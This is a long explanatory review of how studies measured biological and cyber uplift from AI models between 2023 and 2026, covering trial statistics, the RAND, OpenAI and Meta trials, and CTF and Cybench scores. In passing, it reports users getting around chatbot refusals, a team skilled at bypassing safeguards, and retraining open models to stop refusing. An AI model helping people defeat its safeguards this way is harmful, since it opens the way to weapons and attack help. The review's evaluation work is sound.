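# Measured biological and cyber uplift from AI models, 2023–2026

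## What uplift trials and capability tests measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about virology and write working computer code. These abilities are useful for developing vaccines and defending networks, but also for making pathogens and attacking networks. Since 2023, researchers, government institutes and the companies that build the models have tried to measure how much the models could help with dangerous biology and with breaking into computer systems. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it.

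*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several uses of the word "uplift" and finds that they conflict. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance as uplift, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ties the word to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next, a comparison that involves no people. The word also suggests an improvement, although the measured effect can be zero or negative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls "human uplift study" a misnomer for that reason, but keeps the term because the field has settled on it.

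### Uplift as a number

An uplift trial is an experiment that assigns people to work with or without an AI model and compares their results. The people who work without it are the control group, and they normally keep ordinary internet access. If a share p₁ of the people with the model succeed, and a share p₀ of the control group, there are two common ways to state the uplift:

- difference = p₁ − p₀, in percentage points
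- ratio = p₁ / p₀

Suppose a hypothetical trial has a hard task and an easy one, with 100 people in each group. On the hard task, 2 people succeed without the model and 6 with it. On the easy task, 50 succeed without it and 70 with it. The difference is 4 percentage points on the hard task and 20 on the easy one, so the model seems to matter more for the easy task. The ratio is 3 on the hard task and 1.4 on the easy one, which suggests the opposite. Both calculations are correct, but the ratio is sensitive to small changes when few people in the control group succeed. One more success in that group on the hard task would reduce the ratio from 3 to 2 and the difference from 4 points to 3.

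Published trials use both forms. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. Participants did biology tasks on a computer, such as answering questions, planning or designing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a wet lab, where people handle cells, DNA and liquids. In that trial, 4 of the 77 novices with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of the 76 in the control group (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. The interval around the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with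 either a large drop in the completion rate or a more than twofold increase.

Measured uplift depends on what the control group is allowed to use. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that uplift is "always relative to something", and that baseline is changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that search engines now have AI built in, so an internet-only group may get AI help without asking for it. If that happens, measured uplift shrinks even though the model is no less useful.

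Uplift also depends on who takes part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and well-funded groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms once they combine it with specialists and equipment. The paper also advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories, so the 4.16 and the 0.79 should not be treated as measurements of the same quantity.

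### Trials, scores and decisions

Human trials are the only evidence that measures uplift directly. If access to the model is randomly assigned, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the model. But trials are slow, and each covers only one set of models, one task and one kind of participant. A team that wants to test the next model has to recruit new people. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people who ran them. The median study had 110 participants, and three of the studies were never going to be made public, for proprietary or security reasons.

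Researchers disagree about what small trials are useful for. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should drop formal hypothesis testing and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05. Detailed description can explain why a model helped or failed to help, but it cannot establish whether the help grew between 2023 and 2026, which is hard to determine without estimates that include their uncertainty.

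A capability score measures how well a model does a set of tasks with no human participant. Testers can rerun the same tasks on every new model within days, so most of the long data series consist of capability scores. In many recent tests the model works as an agent, using tools such as a command line or a web browser over many steps. Its score then depends partly on the token budget, the amount of text it may read and write during one attempt.

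A threshold decision is a developer's yes-or-no judgement that a model has, or may have, reached a defined level of dangerous capability. Developers base these decisions on trials and test scores, but may also act as a precaution when they can no longer rule out a danger. The definitions of these levels vary in what they require. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, defines "material uplift" as the gain over other publicly available tools, which only a comparison can establish. Another of its criteria is instruction as accurate, clear and deep as that of an educator with a doctorate, which a model could meet even if nobody had learned anything from it.

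### The main types of test

Question benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems in virology experiments. These tests cost little to repeat, but they saturate when models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish between them.

In a wet-lab trial, participants carry out physical procedures and researchers check the results, such as whether the cells a participant has grown are alive. The work takes days or weeks, so a trial can cover only a few procedures. The biology trials described here use safe procedures as stand-ins for dangerous work.

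A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained hacking exercise. The player must find and exploit a weakness in a small system, then prove success by producing a hidden string of text. Scoring is automatic, and difficulty ranges from beginner exercises to problems that take professionals many hours.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attacker must complete a long chain of steps, such as breaking into one machine and moving from there to others. Testers can count the steps completed as well as the runs in which the attacker finishes the whole chain. A range is closer to a real intrusion than a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, although many ranges lack human defenders to respond to an attack.

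A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 80%. Testers record how long experts need for each of many tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve of its success rate against task length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The horizon has no built-in maximum, but estimates become unreliable once a model can do nearly all the longest tasks in the set.

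### Why a model can beat experts and still add little to a novice

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A few months later, the wet-lab trial found that novices who could use o3 and other leading models completed the core tasks no more often than the control group. One of the trial's organizers compares the two results in a post for METR, a research organization that tests AI models.

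Part of the explanation is that much laboratory skill is manual and visual. A novice has to keep cells free of contamination and judge by sight whether they are healthy, which is easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading a written answer. Hong and colleagues report that participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Benchmark questions also come from experts, who know the technical terms and which details matter. A novice in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. In the trial's molecular cloning task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

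Using a model more did not obviously help. Four in ten of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, and neither the number of images nor the amount of text exchanged predicted who succeeded at growing cells. Novices also failed to get the full benefit of the models' ability in the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, where models working alone often scored higher than novices using models.

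A trial can also miss a model's help with one stage of a long procedure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has three independent stages and that novices pass them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 30%. About 5.4% of them finish. If a model raises only the first probability, to 75%, 6.8% finish. A trial with 150 people would almost certainly miss that difference. Something like this may have happened in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

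High scores on capability tests show what a more skilled user, or an agent with the right tools, might get out of a model. They are weak evidence of how much the model would help a beginner.

### The models, 2023 to late 2026

Most of the tests cover models from three American companies. The table gives the month each model was first released, counting previews and restricted releases, and leaves out many smaller versions.

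| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | Claude 2 (July) | Gemini 1.0 (December) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1 (September) | Claude 3 Opus (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February) |
| January–June 2025 | o3 (April) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude Opus 4 (May) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) |
| July–December 2025 | GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.2 (December) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September), Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | Gemini 3 Pro (November) |
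| January–June 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (February), GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Claude Mythos Preview (April), Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May) |
| July–December 2026 | GPT-5.6 (July), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) | Claude Opus 5 (July), Claude Opus 5.5 (September), Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (November) | Gemini 4 Argon (September), Gemini 4 Carbon (October) |

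OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with o1. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to selected organizations. Fable 5, which is for general use, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. A single generation can contain stronger and weaker models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from OpenAI, presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. One name can also cover several checkpoints (saved versions of a model), and later ones can be stronger than the one an outside tester received before release.

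### What would count as a step

Whether dangerous capability has grown steadily or in sudden steps is a question about a series of results over time. The record is stepwise if a release departs from the earlier trend by more than the uncertainty, on a scale that is neither capped nor cut into yes and no. In symbols, let y be the new model's result, ŷ the value that the trend of earlier models predicts for its release date, and s the standard error of that prediction. The quantity to look at is

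(y − ŷ) / s

A value above about 2 suggests a trend break, meaning the new result is further from the earlier trend than the trend's uncertainty explains. The error s has to include the scatter of the earlier models around their trend, the uncertainty in the trend's slope, and the measurement error in the new result. With only a handful of earlier models, s is large and poorly known, so the threshold should be higher than 2. A short series can therefore fail to show a real step.

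Suppose that time horizons have been doubling every six months, that the last model reached 4 hours, and that the trend predicts 8 hours for a model released six months later, with a plausible range from 4 to 16. A result of 12 hours would be within that range, even though it is three times the previous record, while a result of 40 hours would be well outside it. Each result has to be compared with the trend's prediction for its release date, because models released a year apart will differ more than models released a month apart even when progress is steady.

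The conditions on the scale rule out much of the evidence. If older models already score 95% on a benchmark, a far better model can gain at most 5 points, so a real step may be invisible. A yes-or-no result can make smooth progress look like a step, because it changes from no to yes when ability passes a threshold. Human trials seldom form a series, because each new trial tends to change the models, the task and the participants together. Any case for or against steps therefore has to rely mainly on capability scores, but trials are needed to tell whether a higher score means more help for anyone.

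Whether capability rises along a trend or in steps matters because precautions take time to build. The METR post estimates that current filters for dangerous requests took teams of engineers months to develop, while a company typically has only days or a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. If capability follows a trend, developers and governments can estimate the earliest plausible date for a dangerous level and prepare before then. If it rises in steps, they may not find out until they test a finished model. Human trials take longer than such tests. The wet-lab trial took four people more than a year of work, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The post proposes large trials about twice a year, which could leave a step undetected for months. It says this delay may be tolerable when a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls,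 but not when a release cannot be reversed.

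## The first biology trials, 2023–2024: no clear advantage over the internet

In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) warned that chatbots could help people cause a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to do this. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. Within the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that might cause a pandemic, outlined how scientists make such viruses, and pointed the groups to published methods and commercial suppliers. Two groups encountered occasional refusals, which they got around with widely known tricks, and the third encountered none.

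Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified pandemic pathogens, language models would make them "widely accessible", even to people with little laboratory training. They wanted outside experts to test every model larger than GPT-3 before its release, and all makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They also proposed that developers remove the most dangerous publications, which they estimated at under 1% of the biomedical literature, from training data.

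The exercise could not measure uplift because it had no control group working without chatbots. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices. The findings are based on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The chatbots missed an essential requirement for making one of the four viruses. Soice and colleagues call their work a qualitative classroom exercise and acknowledge that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

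### RAND's trial of attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published in January 2024, was the first study with a control group. In this RAND exercise, 45 researchers played attackers in 15 teams of three. Each team had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours of work per person, to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. The attackers were a doomsday cult in one scenario and a private military company in another.

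Twelve of the teams formed the main comparison. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two language models available in summer 2023. RAND did not name the models, which kept their ordinary safeguards. Most participants were not novices. RAND aimed to give each of the 12 teams a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models well.

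Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans for feasibility in their own field, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), with 7 or more counting as satisfactory. The experts scored each plan once, met to discuss their disagreements, and then scored it again. RAND combined the two kinds of score into one:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalizes lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 in both fields has a viability of 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

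The internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points lower. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no plan reached a satisfactory score.

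The chat logs and the teams' comments help explain this result. The first model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to web searches. The second answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought that using it might have slowed them down.

Differences between teams mattered more than access to a model. RAND added two teams whose members knew little about biology or language models, and they produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans despite having a model. Another added team, skilled at getting around safeguards, produced the best plan, with a score of 5.24. RAND attributes that score to careful reading of scientific papers, not to the model. Only four experts scored this plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With so few teams, one unusual team could shift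 the averages. An internet-only team, for example, spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.

### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

Within a week, OpenAI published a larger trial with a different design, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It included 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet plus GPT-4.

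Participants worked individually on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. They had five hours, but the median participant took about three, and only two did not finish. The control group could not use any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines.

The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. Neither version had tools for browsing the web or analyzing data.

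Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that had also helped design and run the RAND exercise, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. Its graders, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the necessary details) and innovation (whether it offered new approaches). OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

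Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher on accuracy and 0.41 points higher on completeness. GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks seem easier, and innovation scores were low in every group.

Only the experts had the version of GPT-4 without refusals, so their larger gain does not show that GPT-4 was more useful to people who already knew more. The gain in completeness may partly reflect the length of the answers. OpenAI points out that GPT-4 tends to write long answers, whereas people who search the web do not write down every relevant detail they find.

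The control groups could also find a lot of useful information online. OpenAI found that detailed methods and troubleshooting advice were easier to find there than it had expected, which left less for a model to add.

### The correction for multiple comparisons and the 8-point bar

OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant. That conclusion depended on how it accounted for the number of comparisons. OpenAI tested each measure on each task, separately for experts and students. It does not state the total, but five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant would make 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect, 50 independent tests at the usual significance level of 0.05 would still have a 92% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

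To guard against this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, m:

corrected level = 0.05 / m

With 50 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant. In groups of 25, only a very large effect would meet that standard. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

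To estimate whether the gains mattered in practice, OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task, the level it treated as justifying more concern. On almost every task, more people reached this threshold with GPT-4 than without it, but none of these differences was significant either. OpenAI does not say whether it chose the threshold before seeing the scores. A threshold of 7 gave similar results, and on most tasks too few people scored 9 or 10 for a higher one to be informative. Any such threshold discards information, since an improvement from 3 to 7, for example, would not be counted.

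The psychologist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI had underreported the risk. He said the correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated hypotheses and report whichever one succeeds, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. Marcus also noted that on all five tasks, more experts reached the 8-point bar with GPT-4 than without it, which he compared to five coins all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the bar, compared with 1 of the 25 without it.

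Marcus is right that a single test of total accuracy fits the trial's purpose better than dozens of separate tests, and that it would have reversed the verdict. But OpenAI lists five outcome measures without naming one as the main outcome. If researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they bring back the risk of false positives that the correction for multiple tests is supposed to reduce. Marcus called for a follow-up with more experts and a single test registered in advance.

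His other two arguments are weaker. The coin comparison works only if the five tasks are independent, but the same people did all of them. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain a few stronger biologists, it would probably lead on most tasks. The result of 4 against 1 could also easily be chance. If five of the 50 experts were going to reach the bar with or without a model, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

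Matthew Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, raised a different problem with the scoring, which gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones. Someone who got everything else right could score about as low as someone who got nothing right. OpenAI reasoned that a failure at a basic step would stop a real project, but the rule could also hide any help that GPT-4 gave with later steps.

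OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Marcus, but it had already conceded part of his case in its original write-up. It noted that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, while a false negative may be much worse when the purpose is to detect danger. Although its results were not statistically significant, OpenAI interpreted them as a sign that GPT-4 without refusals may improve experts' access to information about biological threats.

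### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Meta ran a similar trial for its Llama 3 models, released in 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. The control teams used only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, with web search, the ability to run code, and a collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. These teams had more tools than the participants in OpenAI's trial.

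Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it analyzed the two model sizes and the biological and chemical scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making biological or chemical attacks more likely. Anyone can download Llama 3 and retrain it to stop refusing requests, so the decision to release it should depend on how much the model helps without its safeguards.

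| Trial | Participants | Time allowed | Model | Result compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 45 researchers in teams of three | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Two unnamed models with safeguards | −0.22 on a 9-point scale in the main comparison of 12 teams, not significant |
| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students, working alone | 5 hours | GPT-4, without refusals for experts only | Accuracy +0.88 (experts) and +0.25 (students) on a 10-point scale, not significant after correction |
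| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Teams of two | 6 hours | Llama 3 with search, code and papers | No significant uplift |

### What "no significant difference" means

A non-significant result is one that chance could plausibly produce even if the model had no effect, but it does not show that the effect is zero. RAND's figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 around the difference of −0.22. The data are therefore compatible with the models making the plans clearly worse or clearly better. RAND estimated that its sample could have detected a change of about 1 point, so the study could have missed smaller effects.

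Even a gain of 0.8 points, the upper end of the interval, would raise the average plan only from 3.5 to 4.3, still far below the satisfactory score of 7. RAND's trial is therefore reasonable evidence that these two models, with their safeguards on, did not bring teams like these close to a workable plan, but poor evidence on whether the models helped a little.

OpenAI's trial is harder to interpret, because the gains were positive but whether they were statistically significant depends on the analysis. Even if the 0.88-point gain is real, nobody knows how much it would help an attacker, and OpenAI said it did not know what size of gain would be dangerous. All three trials tested only written answers or plans, not whether anyone could carry out the laboratory work.

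### How the results entered the policy debate

The trials appeared while the US government was deciding how to regulate AI. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required companies to test whether their most advanced models could be used to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the findings to the government. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because they offered no information that wasn't already on the internet.

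Some public summaries made stronger claims than the studies themselves. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), published in a newsletter for policy readers, described existing models as "not capable of helping to facilitate" an attack. Walsh thought both RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their conclusions, since they had tested planning and access to information but not the ability to create a weapon.

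Others suspected that OpenAI had a motive to play down its results. Gizmodo presented the study as an attempt to ease policymakers' concerns after the executive order. Walsh also saw a possible conflict of interest when companies pay for studies of their own models, but noted that independent researchers do not automatically get access to special versions such as the GPT-4 without refusals. OpenAI's study had the more obvious conflict of interest, but only it could rule out refusals as an explanation, at least for the experts.

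### Was the evidence for biological risk thin?

Little research had been published by the end of 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) compared four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks: the MIT exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and a test of Claude 3 in which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving the number of participants. Gryphon Scientific had been involved in three of the four.

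Peppin and colleagues argued that concern about biological risk exceeded what this evidence supported. None of the studies with an internet-only comparison had demonstrated a statistically significant gain. An attacker with a good plan also still has to obtain materials, use a well-equipped laboratory and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that linked better access to information with success at these later steps. The rarity of past biological attacks is consistent with these difficulties. RAND's report cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 involved a biological weapon.

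They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and warned against reading their paper as dismissing that risk. They recommended that researchers study the whole chain of steps behind an attack and pay more attention to models trained specifically on biological data.

Peppin and colleagues argue more convincingly that the evidence was thin than that the risk was low. They write that access to information through current models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" compared with the internet. The trials cannot support such a firm statement, given RAND's wide interval and the footnote in OpenAI's study. Peppin and colleagues' point about laboratory work is more convincing, because none of the early trials had tested it.

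Another objection is that the trials used weak models, which often refused to help. RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023, and by December 2024 OpenAI had released o1. As Peppin and colleagues acknowledge, OpenAI reported that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI still rated the risk as limited, because non-experts would lack the necessary hands-on skills.

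*Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a 2024 essay, argues that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. But if a model fails because it refuses to answer, the test has measured its safeguards and not its knowledge. This is a serious limitation of the RAND trial, which included no model without safeguards. It matters less for OpenAI's result with experts, who had a version that did not refuse and still gained less than one point out of ten.

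Some assessments changed considerably in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" level of biological risk in its safety framework. RAND itself published Brent and McKelvey's (2025) *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which used examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, from the research organization Epoch AI, was more cautious. It found no strong evidence in the existing tests that models could enable amateurs to develop such weapons, largely because the tests were so uninformative.

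## Early cyber tests, 2023 to mid-2025: from beginner exercises to the first expert task

Cyber testing, like biology testing, began with questions to chatbots. Before an international AI summit in Britain in November 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) worked with the security company Trail of Bits to assess how much a chatbot could help a novice attack a computer system. Trail of Bits' specialists divided an attack into stages and small tasks, and scored language models against experts on each task.

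UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that the models might help a novice with only "a limited number of tasks". In many cases a web search gave broadly the same information, although models were sometimes faster and could coach a user through a problem. But they were often wrong, which could leave a novice worse off. These findings came from expert judgement, without a control group.

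### From answers to actions

By May 2024, UK AISI had moved to testing agents on capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). In *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, it reports giving unnamed public models a command line, a file editor and the ability to run code. Eighty-three tasks came from a competition for high-school students, 12 came from one for university students, and experts wrote the other 10 privately. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of three attempts.

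The best models solved more than half of the high-school tasks. On the university tasks, they could sometimes work out what a compiled program did but made no progress on the other types of problem. They did about as well on the private tasks as on the public ones, so memorized solutions probably do not explain the scores.

When tests moved from chatbots to agents, models had to carry out their own plans, read error messages and try again. Chatbots had only needed to give advice that looked right to an expert, and a human would still have to carry it out. In a 2023 demonstration by METR, an agent told to steal a volunteer student's password researched the student well and drafted a suitable email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from. An expert grading only the plan and the email might have given the agent a high score.

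Scores on these tests depend heavily on the tools and instructions an agent is given. Anthropic entered Claude in hacking competitions during 2025 and found that, in one of them, Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher passed it the problems through a chat window. It did far better with direct access to an operating system built for security work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how two weeks of improving one agent's instructions and tools raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points with the same underlying model.

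The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 10% chance of success, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one success. Counting the best of ten is reasonable when an attacker can tell at once whether an attempt worked and loses little by failing, but it is misleading when a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

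### UK AISI's four levels of difficulty

UK AISI's series of CTF results goes back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the first generation of ChatGPT. It sorts tasks by the skill a person would need to solve them. A joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the first of which was the British institute's American counterpart, defines four levels:

- technical non-expert: little or no knowledge of security, but some technical skill, such as a software engineer has
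- apprentice: one to three years of professional experience in security
- practitioner: three to ten years
- expert: a veteran with deep knowledge of the field

The scale has two further levels for state-backed attackers, but the institute had no tasks at those levels. The labels are approximate. The later *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes apprentice tasks as needing less than a year of experience.

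The 2024 set had 47 tasks, most of them at the two lower levels. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Level | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert (29 tasks) | 52% | 82% | 90% |
| Apprentice (14 tasks) | 0% | 29% | 36% |

All three models failed three tasks at practitioner level or above. The gap between GPT-4o and the two versions of Claude is large, but the two versions differ by only one task at apprentice level.

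In a second joint report, from December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 scored 79% on the non-expert tasks, below the newer Claude. The report gives its apprentice score as 46% in one place and 36% in another. The early version they tested had trouble using its tools, so its scores may understate what o1 could do.

The improvement is clear over a longer period. According to UK AISI, the best models succeeded at apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% in 2025. These figures are averages over attempts, so they are not comparable with the best-of-ten scores in the table.

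No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. The first success was a milestone, but its date is weak evidence of how fast models were improving, because the December 2024 set contained only two expert-level tasks. A model with a 50% chance of solving each one would still fail both a quarter of the time. A year after the first success, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, with a much larger token budget than the early tests allowed.

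### Meta's trial with Llama 3

While the institutes tested models alone, Meta tested whether a model helped people. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes a trial with 62 Meta employees. Half had experience attacking systems through their jobs, competitions or professional certificates. The other 31 counted as novices, although they had to be familiar with the Linux command line.

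Each participant spent an hour trying to take over a practice machine with a search engine. They then spent an hour on a different machine with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, running without its safeguards. The model had no connection to the machine, so participants copied text between the two. The researchers divided the attack into four phases: scanning the network, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and gaining full control.

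Novices completed 22% more phases with Llama than without it (39 versus 32, or about 1.3 per person versus 1.0), while experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour.

Each participant worked both with and without Llama, so differences in skill between groups could not affect the comparison. Meta randomized which machine each person attacked first, so a difference in difficulty between the two would roughly cancel out. But everyone worked without the model first. Practice from the first hour could make Llama look more useful than it was, while time pressure in sessions that overran could make it look less useful. Randomizing whether people used Llama first or second would have balanced both effects.

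Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or bias in the design, and that the trial could detect only large effects. Yet elsewhere they call the uplift "negligible", and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports "insignificant uplift" for both groups. These summaries, like those of the early biology trials, are closer to a claim of "no effect" than the data justify.

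Of the 31 novices, 22 felt that they had learned faster or more efficiently with Llama, as did 17 of the experts. These opinions had almost no correlation with how much time participants saved.

Meta also ran Llama as an agent in 85 simulated ransomware attacks on a Windows machine. The model found the services running on the network, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low, but noted that they had not tried more elaborate prompts or tools. Google researchers had already shown that these could make a large difference, with an agent that improved scores on an earlier Meta benchmark by as much as 20 times.

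### Cybench and the 11-minute limit

The government tests were mostly private, so outsiders could not rerun them. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University published *Cybench*, a set of 40 professional-level tasks that anyone could use. The tasks came from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024 and covered six areas, including cryptography and web security. The team preferred recent tasks because models were less likely to have seen them in training, and wrote a solution script for each task to confirm that it was solvable.

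The measure of each task's difficulty is its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team in the competition took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a 747-fold spread. First solve time is more objective than an expert's rating, but it is a rough measure because the competitions differed in the size and skill of their teams, and the clock started with the competition, even if no one was working on the task yet.

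The team tested eight models, giving each one attempt of up to 15 steps per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, 7 of 40 (17.5%). GPT-4o solved 12.5%, and o1-preview solved 10%. No model solved any task that had taken the fastest humans more than 11 minutes.

The team also broke each task into smaller questions to give credit for partial progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44% on these questions and o1-preview scored 47%, although both completed few of the whole tasks.

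The 11-minute limit depended on the set-up. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published new Cybench results that included the same June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now allowed up to 100 steps per attempt. Its average success rate was 26%, and it solved one 32-minute task in all ten attempts. US AISI had also changed the agent and repaired faulty tasks, so the extra steps may not explain the whole gain. In the same tests, o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

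The Stanford team had expected Cybench to stay relevant for years, but Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated it by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

### Why scores keep returning to zero

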